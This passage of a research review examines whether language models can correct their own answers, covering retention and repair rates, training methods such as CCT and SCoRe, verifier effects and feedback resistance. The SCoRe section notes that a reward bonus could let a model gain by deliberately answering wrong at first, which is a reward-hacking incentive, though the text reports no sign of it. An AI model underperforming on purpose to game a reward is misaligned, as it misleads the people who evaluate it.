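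Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest limit. That could be a mistake if the loop runs for only a few rounds. On BoolQ, the confidence prompt has a slightly higher limit than the neutral one, but the model changes its answers so rarely that the confidence prompt would not become the more accurate of the two until round 12.

Worked examples in the prompt had the same effect as instructions. When the examples showed a model keeping a right answer, the model kept more of its right answers and fixed fewer of its wrong ones. Examples of a model fixing a wrong answer had the opposite effect. With an even mixture of the two, the model behaved much as it did with no examples.

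### Training both abilities together

Yang and colleagues had more success with training. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the right answer to a question. Their method, Confidence-and-Critique Improvement Tuning (CCT), adds an earlier answer to the question. In some training examples the earlier answer is right and the model learns to repeat it, and in others it is wrong and the model learns to replace it. They tested CCT on Llama2-7B:

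| Task | Training | First answer | After revision | Retention | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Ordinary | 39.3% | 40.3% | 75.2% | 17.7% |
| | CCT | 36.0% | 44.2% | 89.9% | 18.4% |
| MMLU | Ordinary | 48.6% | 48.9% | 70.3% | 28.6% |
| | CCT | 51.2% | 55.5% | 85.5% | 24.0% |
| BoolQ | Ordinary | 63.6% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 42.8% |
| | CCT | 62.4% | 74.0% | 83.7% | 57.8% |

CCT clearly improved both the retention rate and the repair rate on BoolQ. On GSM8K, nearly all the improvement was in retention, and on MMLU the repair rate fell. Accuracy after revision was still higher on all three tasks. First answers got slightly worse on two of them, but combining CCT with ordinary fine-tuning largely prevented this.

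The training data needs a mixture of correct and incorrect earlier answers. When every earlier answer in the BoolQ training data was wrong, the model learned to reverse whatever answer it saw. Its repair rate was 98.9% and its retention rate 1.3%, so revision reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 41.5%. Under the recurrence, another round would bring accuracy back to about 58%, and it would keep swinging back and forth after that. Yang and colleagues' later paper treats a as lying between 0 and 1, but here it is about −0.98. The critical prompt on BoolQ also gives a slightly negative a.

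### What a perfect verifier changes

A perfect verifier accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. If the loop returns accepted answers without revising them, the retention rate becomes 1. U is then also 1, and the formula reduces to

Acc_t = 1 − (1 − CS)^t · (1 − Acc_0)

Accuracy can no longer fall, and it approaches 100% as long as the repair rate is above zero. With the GSM8K rates, Llama3-8B would reach 84.0% after one round and 98.5% after five. GPT-4 Turbo would reach 95.1% after one round and 98.4% after five, instead of declining. Early stopping had this effect in iFlip, where the classifier that ended the loop also defined success.

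Putting the verdict in the prompt works slightly less well, because the model can still change a right answer. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models whether each of their answers to a four-option mathematics task was correct. The models kept between 97% and 99.9% of their right answers. Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral-Large corrected similar shares of their wrong answers, 16.8% and 17.1%, but kept 99.9% and 97.8% of their right ones. If those rates held over repeated rounds, Llama's accuracy would approach 99.4% and Mistral's only 88.6%, because even small losses of right answers matter when few wrong ones are corrected.

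The repair rates probably would not hold. A model that rejected a wrong first answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time, twice as often as these two models were. They may have repeated their original answers or tended to choose another wrong option.

### When the rates change between rounds

Yang and colleagues (2025) start their derivation with single questions, each with its own retention and repair rates. They treat these rates as the same in every round because the prompt contains only the latest answer. For a whole dataset, though, CL is the average retention rate over the questions the model currently has right, and CS is the average repair rate over those it currently has wrong. Both groups change as the loop runs.

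Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. It has an 80% chance of repairing each of 25 wrong answers and no chance of repairing the other 25. With a perfect verifier, the first round repairs 20 answers on average, so the measured repair rate is 40%.

| Round | Accuracy if the repair rate stays at 40% | Actual expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| 3 | 89.2% | 74.8% |
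| 5 | 96.1% | 75.0% |

The formula is right for the first round but far too optimistic afterwards. It can also overestimate later losses, because a model tends to spoil its most fragile right answers first, and the rest are safer. A model like GPT-4 Turbo might therefore stop declining before it reaches the calculated limit. Whether accuracy is rising or falling, the real curve will tend to flatten sooner than the predicted one.

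Yang and colleagues checked the assumption. Both rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B, and curves predicted from a single revision closely matched five actual rounds across a range of models and tasks. One possible reason is that their main experiments had no verifier. Easy questions could go wrong again after being corrected, so the wrong answers would not come to include only hard questions. They also report a good fit in a simulation with a perfect verifier.

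In another test, Llama3-8B's accuracy always converged to the same level when its starting accuracy was set to values from 0% to 100%. This is good evidence that the starting point doesn't affect that model's final accuracy. The result doesn't require the dataset-wide average rates to stay constant, because fixed rates for each question would be enough to produce it.

Other experiments fit the constant-rate assumption less well. Li also ran the unaided-repair test for three rounds. If the one-round repair rates had continued, GPT-3.5 would have fixed 61% of its errors, Claude 3 Haiku 64% and DeepSeek 42%. The reported figures were 68%, 61% and 20%. The assumption holds reasonably well for the two weaker models, but DeepSeek made almost no progress after the first round. DeepSeek had only 30 errors, so its estimate is rough, but this pattern would appear if the errors left after the first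 round were harder to fix.

The evidence from programming is stronger. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* covers GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of programming tasks. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if at least one of the model's other first attempts at the same task had passed, a difference that a single repair rate for all failed programs would hide. The first of ten attempts produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed.

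*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that models often fixed syntax errors and crashes quickly, while logic errors remained. Reasoning models kept improving over the rounds, but the others levelled off early.

Reitich tested whether rates estimated for separate steps can be chained to predict final accuracy. Mistral solved arithmetic problems and pairs of linear equations, tried again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2, and passed its answer to Qwen 2.5 for checking and repair. With one set of rates for each step, predictions for new problems were about 12 points too high for the linear equations and 11 points too high for the most complex arithmetic, but 4 to 7 points too low for simpler arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced the error in all six groups. The result supports measuring easy and hard problems separately, although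 the two steps differed from each other, unlike the rounds of an ordinary loop.

When the prompt includes earlier drafts, as in Self-Refine, the next answer can depend on more than the latest one. The history is meant to prevent repeated mistakes, but it might instead anchor the model to them. In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, including the full history did not improve recovery overall and lowered it by 7.5 points on the hardest tasks. Many of the programs that never recovered were identical in all ten attempts. If a model keeps repeating a wrong answer, its repair rate for that question is effectively zero, regardless of the average repair rate in the first round.

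### Two ways for accuracy to level off

Accuracy can stay the same between rounds while individual answers keep changing. At its calculated accuracy limit of 84.4%, Llama3-8B would still change about 7 right answers to wrong ones and correct about 7 wrong ones per 100 problems in each round. Accuracy would also stay flat if the model stopped changing its answers, so a developer would have to compare the answers from successive rounds to tell the two cases apart.

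Accuracy often changes little after the first round. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports little change after the first of five rounds in most of its experiments, with both free-form and multiple-choice answers. Tao and colleagues tested up to five revisions with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and found almost no improvement after the first. On the same task, newer models did not benefit from even one revision. GPT-5-mini's accuracy went from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%.

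Accuracy would also stay flat across rounds if a model ignored its earlier answers and answered every question afresh. For example, a model might always get 80 questions right and get another 20 right half the time. On average, it would get 90 right in the first round. In the second, it would get 85 of those 90 right again, along with 5 of the 10 it had missed. The 94% retention rate and 50% repair rate would look like signs of confidence and useful self-criticism, even though the model never examined its earlier answers and its accuracy stayed at 90%.

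In moral self-correction, the text itself seems to stabilize over repeated rounds. Liu, Mao and colleagues ran tests of 5 or 10 rounds. Performance levelled off after about six rounds on average for removing toxic language, and usually after the first round for multiple-choice questions. It also levelled off on other tasks, including resisting prompts designed to elicit harmful content. The researchers' prompts included the whole conversation, so convergence doesn't require showing the model only its latest answer.

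One proposed explanation for the convergence is that the instruction activates a moral concept inside the model, which reduces the model's uncertainty and so makes its responses vary less. The concept was measured by comparing the model's internal activations with the weights of a classifier trained to recognise toxic text. Changes in this measure between two rounds predicted with 83% accuracy whether uncertainty would rise or fall. This is evidence that the two are closely connected, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other.

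The stable state also depends on the instruction. When Liu, Mao and colleagues inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the internal measure of toxicity rose immediately, even after several rounds of moral instructions. They excluded reasoning tasks, where a model can settle on a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

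## When models improve their answers without outside information

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether a language model can improve its answer just by reviewing it. Early papers reported large gains on reasoning problems, but Huang and colleagues found that accuracy fell once the revision process no longer had access to the correct answers. Later experiments have had mixed results. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks, the initial prompts and the methods researchers compared with revision.

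### How answer keys inflated early results

Huang and colleagues repeated earlier experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. They used grade-school math problems from GSM8K, five-option questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and questions that require combining several facts from HotpotQA. Each model answered, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again, for up to two rounds. One version of the experiment stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, as in the earlier work, while the other had the model review every answer.

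| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, key stops the loop | Revised, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the key, the loop never revises a right answer, so accuracy can only rise. To show how little such a rise proves, the researchers calculated what would happen if random guesses replaced the model's revisions on CommonSenseQA. A wrong answer leaves four options, so the first guess has a 1 in 4 chance of being right and the second a 1 in 3 chance. Together they remove half of the errors:

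1 − (3/4) · (2/3) = 1/2

Two rounds of guessing would raise GPT-3.5's score to 87.9% and GPT-4's to 91.0%. GPT-4 scores lower than that when it revises its own answers. Four rounds of guessing would raise both models' scores to 100%.

The prompt probably contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA without the answer key. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of them. The same thing happened in a mathematics example. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When prompted to find problems with this answer, it wrote that it had made a mistake and changed the total to $37.50.

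Other feedback prompts didn't help on GSM8K either. Huang and colleagues add that searching for a prompt that works would bring in outside information, because the search needs questions with known answers. This standard seems too strict in practice, since a developer has to find the prompt only once. But they point out that a developer could put the same effort into the first prompt and avoid the extra model calls.

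### What a fair test requires

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found no major study in which prompting alone reliably improved a model's best first answers on general tasks. They found better evidence that models can improve their answers when they get reliable external feedback or are fine-tuned on large amounts of data, often more than 100,000 examples.

The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for instance, can check each name separately, as a method called Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) does. In Game of 24, the model can check a solution by doing the arithmetic.

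Kamoi and colleagues distinguish two claims that papers often conflate: that revision improves on the best first answer available with the same information, and that revision beats other methods. The second claim requires a comparison with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation.

Weak first prompts have affected some well-known results. Self-Refine tested models on writing text that includes up to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly tell the model to include all of them, but the feedback prompt had it look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5's first drafts covered more concepts than Self-Refine's revised drafts had, and revising these first drafts made them worse. Revision did improve Self-Refine's original drafts, but this doesn't show that revision was necessary. Kamoi and colleagues found the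 same problem in research on harmful language, where the model often isn't told to avoid harm until the revision.

The usual alternative for the same amount of compute is *self-consistency*, in which the model answers the same question several times and the system returns the most common answer. One round of critique and revision takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five, so the natural comparison is a vote among three or five answers. Huang and colleagues found that *multi-agent debate*, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers, did no better than a vote among the same number of responses. Another alternative is to generate several answers and have a verifier choose one, which works especially well if a program can do the checking.

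### Tasks with answers that are easy to check

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they expected a second look to help. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model receives a formula made of clauses such as "x1 or not x2 or x3" and has to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses.

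They also used BBEH, which has 23 kinds of difficult reasoning puzzles; multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), an expert-level test; and three word games. The model reviewed and revised its answer in one step for SAT and the games, but wrote a critique first for BBEH and HLE. The table shows results before and after revision, as percentages of correct answers for SAT, BBEH and HLE and as game scores for the rest. The Gemini Pro row shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for SAT, BBEH and Codenames, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's for the rest.

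| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE | Wordle | Hangman | Codenames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.62 → 64.96 | 17.04 → 25.67 | 27.75 → 26.50 | 9.50 → 12.50 | 0.018 → 0.003 | 34.17 → 35.83 | 1.178 → 1.215 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.64 → 93.59 | 28.75 → 31.92 | 35.00 → 34.50 | 11.00 → 13.50 | 0.307 → 0.365 | 42.92 → 43.75 | 0.990 → 0.889 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.63 → 92.74 | 35.34 → 46.99 | 39.00 → 42.75 | 13.50 → 20.00 | 0.039 → 0.060 | 42.50 → 51.67 | 0.950 → 1.030 |
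| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.68 → 82.91 | 38.20 → 43.40 | 42.00 → 47.75 | 16.50 → 23.50 | 0.088 → 0.275 | 46.67 → 48.75 | 1.198 → 1.289 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.00 → 100 | 80.88 → 82.30 | 84.00 → 85.07 | 34.16 → 35.40 | 0.423 → 0.437 | 55.83 → 58.33 | 1.890 → 2.068 |

Results improved in 31 of the 35 combinations, and 19 of the improvements were statistically significant. These results are much more positive than those from 2023. The gains were largest on SAT, where revision fixed about half of Mistral's wrong answers and nearly three quarters of Claude's. It made a right answer wrong on at most 2.1% of the formulas.

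On BBEH and HLE, revision spoiled right answers on up to 13.25% of the questions. Even that figure understates the damage, because it is a share of all questions, including those the model got wrong at first. As a share of the answers that were initially right, the published figures imply these losses:

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
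|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 6% | 0% | <1% | <1% | 0% |
| BBEH, open answers | 24% | 24% | 7% | 25% | <1% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35% | 38% | 8% | 23% | 3% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 63% | 77% | 63% | 52% | 27% |

On HLE, four of the five models changed most of their right answers to wrong ones, and their accuracy rose only because they changed even more wrong answers to right ones. This looks more like random switching than correction. If the questions have about five options each, random guessing would score about 20%, which is higher than any of these four models scored at first, so random changes could have raised their accuracy.

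Stav and colleagues tested whether ease of checking explains the gains by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each kind of BBEH puzzle from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers were to verify and how much reasoning it required. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points on puzzles about who is lying and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations.

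The pattern has exceptions. Zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who lives where from a list of clues, had the largest gain (16.2 points) but a verifiability rating of only 36. Bracket-matching puzzles had the highest rating, 83, but gained 3.1 points. The correlation between verifiability and gain was significant for three of the five models individually.

Revision can also fail to help even when an answer is easy to check. The model still has to carry out the check correctly. In Wan and colleagues' tests, one round of Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Game of 24 by more than 30 points.

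The wording of the SAT prompts may have affected the result. The revision prompt told the model to verify every clause one by one, while the first prompt only told it to find values that satisfy them all. Stav and colleagues say they made sure that the revision prompts introduced no new task information. The SAT revision prompt added nothing about the formula, but it did add a procedure, which can help as much as a fact. A first prompt with the same procedure might have produced some of the gain.

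They also did not compare revision with repeated sampling. A rough comparison is possible for SAT, because a program can instantly pick out a correct answer. If a model solves a share p of the formulas in one attempt, two independent attempts will on average solve at most

1 − (1 − p)²

For Claude Haiku 4.5, this limit is 94.1%, just above the 93.59% it reached by revising. The limits for DeepSeek (95.4%) and Gemini Flash Lite (84.5%) are also slightly above their results. Two attempts would probably score below these limits in practice, since a model tends to fail on the same formulas each time, so revision might well do better than a second attempt. Mistral reached 64.96% by revising, which exceeds its limit of 57.3%, so a second attempt alone is unlikely to explain its improvement.

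The word games show that revision can lower scores when there is no clear standard of correctness. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude changed 98.7% of its clues on review and its score fell, while the other models changed between 38% and 85% and improved. Small differences in these games may be noise, though, since Mistral's Wordle score fell from 0.018 to 0.003 with a recorded revision rate of 0.0%.

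### Results across methods, answer formats and small models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares many correction methods on the same questions, about 100 from each of seven datasets. The table gives average accuracy for several models on five of the datasets, with methods that use no outside tools. AQuA and MATH contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains expert-level science questions.

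| Method | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain first answer | 80.0% | 18.6% | 86.5% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt, no revision | 78.0% | 16.5% | 92.0% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| RCI | 76.3% | 20.0% | 87.0% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| CoVe | 78.5% | 37.4% | 92.2% | 71.1% | 79.3% |
| Self-Refine | 81.1% | 40.7% | 91.7% | 69.5% | 81.8% |
| Reflexion without tools | 63.9% | 19.3% | 67.6% | 48.3% | 65.0% |

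The results for RCI, the source of most of the prompts Huang and colleagues used, fit their conclusion fairly well. RCI barely changed accuracy on GSM8K and lowered it on CommonSenseQA. Reflexion, a method designed to use external signals, did much worse without them on most datasets.

CoVe and Self-Refine look more successful, but some of their gains have simpler explanations. On GSM8K, telling the model to reason step by step worked as well as revising. On GPQA, the gains are very large, but the first answers were right less often than random guesses among the usual four options would be. This suggests a weak first prompt or a problem with how the answers were read. Self-Refine's 6.7-point gain on MATH is harder to dismiss, because the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy there.

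Extra computation may still explain part of the improvement. In a separate analysis of token use on MATH, CoVe raised accuracy from 68.5% to 75.0%, but used an average of 2,019 tokens per problem, compared with 791 for a plain answer. Tie and colleagues did not include a vote among several plain answers, which would have shown whether a simpler method could achieve the same gain with the same number of tokens.

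Answer format might matter too. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* compares free-form and multiple-choice versions of the same questions, using six mostly small models. Some questions ask what a pronoun refers to, and others invite common misconceptions. Free-form answers changed often. Early changes tended to fix errors, while later ones increasingly turned right answers wrong. Multiple-choice answers rarely changed, so right answers were seldom lost but most errors remained. The proposed explanation is that a model seldom moves to an option to which it initially gave a low probability.

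Other results don't fit this pattern. GPT-3.5 lost nearly half its accuracy on the multiple-choice CommonSenseQA. Four of the five models that Stav and colleagues tested lost a larger share of right answers on multiple-choice BBEH puzzles than on open ones. The prompt may matter more than the format. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, the instruction was just to review earlier responses, whereas Huang and colleagues told the model to find problems.

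Very small models seem to benefit least. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and logic questions, and gave them more help than intrinsic self-correction allows. After a wrong answer, the model received the correct one and wrote a hint that did not reveal it. The model then tried the question again with the hint in its prompt.

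Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4%. The models retried only the questions they had got wrong, so accuracy could not have fallen, and a second attempt without a hint would probably have fixed some of the errors anyway. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails even with the answer in view is unlikely to succeed without it. Their argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because writing a useful hint for a fresh attempt is a different skill from repairing a draft. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and many long hints were repetitive or drifted into continuing the question.

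### Training models to correct themselves

If prompting a model to correct itself is unreliable, training might help. The obvious approach is to fine-tune the model on examples in which a wrong answer becomes right. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and found two problems.

Training a model on example corrections led to two problems. The model learned to fix the mistakes in the training examples but not the new mistakes it made after training, and it learned to leave its answers alone. One version of the training data paired wrong answers with right ones and included examples in which both answers were right, to discourage harmful changes. The resulting model scored 55.0% both before and after revision, and no answer changed from right to wrong or wrong to right.

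Ordinary reinforcement learning had the second problem too. A model can earn a high reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it, and this is easier to learn than revision. The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, SCoRe, works against this in two stages:

1. The model earns a reward for a correct second answer, but a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can therefore raise its reward only by getting better at revising.
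2. The model earns a reward for both answers, plus a bonus for progress between them.

Let r_1 and r_2 be 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the second-stage reward is

r_1 + r_2 + α(r_2 − r_1)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The possible totals are:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
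| Wrong | Right | 1 + α |
| Right | Right | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

Kumar and colleagues recommend setting α above 1. A wrong answer followed by a right one then earns more reward than two right answers, so the model could in principle increase its reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. There is no sign that it did, as first-answer accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

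The next table shows the results on 500 problems from MATH. The last two columns are shares of all the problems.

| Method | First answer | Revised answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Self-Refine | 52.8% | 51.8% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

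The paper's reported gain of 15.6 points is the difference between a loss of 11.2 points from revision before training and a gain of 4.4 after it. The 4.4 points better measure what revision contributed. Most of the change came from the model turning fewer right answers into wrong ones, and it fixed only slightly more wrong answers than before. Both training stages mattered, since revision added only 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus. On a set of programming problems, revision raised the accuracy of a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained with SCoRe from 52.4% to 64.6%.

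Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with extra sampling, using 32 solutions per problem for each. Voting among 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. This is good evidence that revision can be a better use of computation than more sampling, at least for a model trained this way. SCoRe needs correct answers during training but not afterwards. The researchers trained it for only one round of revision, so later rounds might be less effective.

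Several later methods also train models to correct themselves. Wan and colleagues describe S²R, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to verify and correct its work; STaSC, which repeatedly fine-tunes small models on data they generated; and SuperCorrect, which teaches small models reasoning templates and correction. Tie and colleagues report that SuperCorrect scored 70.2% on MATH, compared with a baseline of 41.7%. But they list a single baseline for several models, so it isn't clear how much of this gain came from the training.

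### Revision within the first answer

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and in it they often check a step, reject it and try something else. Their first answer may therefore already be a revision. Kamoi and colleagues cite OpenAI's o1, from 2024, as an early model that learned through reinforcement learning to recognise its own mistakes. An experiment that compares only the final answers before and after a revision prompt does not measure corrections made in the working.

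Models' ability to correct their own errors seems to predate reasoning models. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' step-by-step working and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models, including some without training in long reasoning, recovered within the same answer, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by correcting it without mentioning it. Silver and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning mainly strengthens an existing ability.

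This fits Self-Correction Bench's finding that the word "Wait" often prompted models to correct errors they had missed. Reasoning training may work partly by making models use this ability more often.

A separate revision has less to add if a model has already checked its work. Tie and colleagues tested correction methods on DeepSeek-V3, which they class as a reasoning model, and found that the methods took considerably more time but left it close to its baseline on most tasks. In Wan and colleagues' tests, Self-Refine made both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 worse on average. The stronger Gemini models that Stav and colleagues tested still improved on every task, though usually by only a point or two. For such models, a larger token budget for the first answer would be a fair alternative to a second round.

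### What outside information adds

A clear way to measure the value of outside information is to have a model revise the same draft with and without it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) did this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 and had another model produce four versions of each, with an error planted in every version, for a total of 2,000 faulty drafts. The model reversed a cause and effect, left out a crucial detail, swapped one name or number for another, or inverted a condition.

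The same model wrote simulated user feedback, which ranged from only saying that the answer was wrong to explaining how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the drafts. The researchers also used 1,000 examples from real conversations in which a user objected to an answer. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision resolved the problem.

| Reviser and drafts | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback |
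|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped both models, especially the weaker one. With planted errors, it removed about two thirds of the failures that Gemini had without it. The figures for real conversations are less reliable because human ratings agreed only weakly with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.24 for real conversations and 0.81 for planted errors.

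Gemini's 86.3% without feedback is impressive, but it isn't evidence that the model can safely review all its answers. Every draft contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how often revision would make a correct draft worse. The errors were also in another model's text, and models tend to spot such errors more easily than their own.

Feedback seemed to make Gemini's revisions worse under a more common kind of evaluation, pairwise comparison. Don-Yehiya and colleagues showed the judge two Gemini revisions of each planted error, one made with feedback and one without, and had it choose the better one. It preferred the revision without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties.

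That preference could be reasonable if both versions had fixed the error and the one without feedback was better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked only at cases where the version with feedback had fixed the error and the other had not. Among Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the fixed version 54.6% of the time when the error was planted and 34% of the time in real conversations. For Qwen's revisions, the figures were 80.9% and 54%.

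Judges may have the most trouble with errors that models can't fix alone. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions of planted errors, it picked the fixed version 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error itself without feedback, but 72.2% if it needed feedback. An evaluation that uses a similar model as the judge could therefore underrate outside information in the cases where it is most useful.

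## Whether models act on accurate feedback

When a revision fails, either the feedback was poor or the generator didn't act on good feedback. Most experiments can't separate these causes, because the model that writes the critique also makes mistakes. In the failed Self-Refine revisions, the generator rarely failed to act on good feedback, but it received little, because nearly all the critiques were bad. Later experiments take the feedback from an answer key, a checklist or a program, and count the errors that remain after revision.

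### Critiques written with the correct answer

In *Feedback Friction*, one model answers a question and a second model criticises each wrong answer. The critic's prompt contains the correct answer, a worked solution for some tasks, and instructions to identify the faulty steps without revealing the answer. A filter masks the answer if the critic reveals it. The first model then tries again, with all its earlier attempts and their critiques in the prompt, until it answers correctly or reaches ten rounds.

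The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and used GPT-4.1 mini as the critic. The nine tasks covered mathematics, general knowledge, exam questions and expert-level science. Detailed critiques helped much more than a bare statement that the answer was wrong. With critiques, Llama-4 Maverick reached 73.3% on the 2024 AIME competition, 26.7 points higher than with the bare statement, and 96.5% on GPQA's science questions, 10.6 points higher.

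Accuracy still levelled off below its ceiling, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the good feedback it received. This ceiling already accounts for the critic's errors, so they don't explain the gap. Even the best models finished 15–25% below the ceiling on AIME, or roughly 5 to 7 of the 30 problems, and 3–8% below on GPQA. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds.

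The gap on GPQA is surprising because a model that eliminated each rejected option would reach the right answer by the fourth attempt. Instead, the models often returned to the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions.

OpenAI's o4-mini classified the questions that the two versions of Claude never got right, and attributed 63–100% of these failures, depending on the task, to Claude not following good feedback. Its classifications matched human ones 96% of the time on a sample. Some of the percentages are probably based on very few questions. For example, the 85.7% for Claude with extended thinking on GPQA could be six failures out of seven.

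The paper calls these failures "feedback resistance", which may not always be fair. In one published example, Llama-4 Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, or Green Revolution. The answer key lists a different crop, and the critique prompts the model to look for an earlier one. But the Green Revolution did begin largely with Norman Borlaug's work on wheat, so keeping the answer was reasonable.

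A geometry problem is a clearer case. It asks how likely a random point in a rectangle is to be closer to the centre than to any corner. Scout assumed that the region near the centre was a half-size rectangle and answered 1/4. The critique explained that the region's boundaries are slanted lines, halfway between the centre and each corner. When asked whether it had updated its understanding, Scout said yes and explained the point correctly. It then described a small square and answered 1/4 again. (The correct answer is 1/2, because each slanted line cuts a quarter of the rectangle in half.)

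Across all the tasks, the models stated over 95% of the time that they understood the feedback and agreed over 96% of the time to update their beliefs. These statements are almost useless for predicting what a model will do.

### Possible causes and remedies

Confidence was the best predictor of whether a model would change a wrong answer. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and calculated the semantic entropy

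H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

where p_i is the estimated probability of the i-th distinct answer. H is zero if all the answers agree. The share of initial errors that the models eventually fixed rose from near zero at the lowest entropy to between 40% and 80% at higher levels. *Feedback Friction* concludes that high confidence on a question predicts resistance to correction.

The way confidence was measured may explain part of this relationship. The prompts for the 50 samples already contained the feedback, so a model that kept giving the same wrong answer would score as highly confident. Confidence before any feedback, measured by average token probability, predicted improvement poorly.

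Other explanations had less support. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant to feedback on questions about well-known people and things. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, so harder arithmetic didn't make it less responsive to feedback. The models also mostly failed on different questions. The three Llama models failed on 29 different GPQA questions between them, but all three failed on only 2 of these. The overlap was larger on AIME, at 5 of 14.

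Two remedies tested on Llama-4 models both left accuracy below the ceiling. Making the output more random in each round barely helped, because the models explored more answers but often missed the right one. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed worked better, including on open questions. On multiple-choice questions this is just elimination, so the improvement there doesn't show that the models used the critiques better.

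### Revising with and without a checklist

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets each item. In guided revision, the next prompt lists the items the answer missed. Without guidance, the model gets no feedback and decides when to stop. The table shows the share of answers that met every item.

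| Model | First answer | Fifth answer, no guidance | Fifth answer, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
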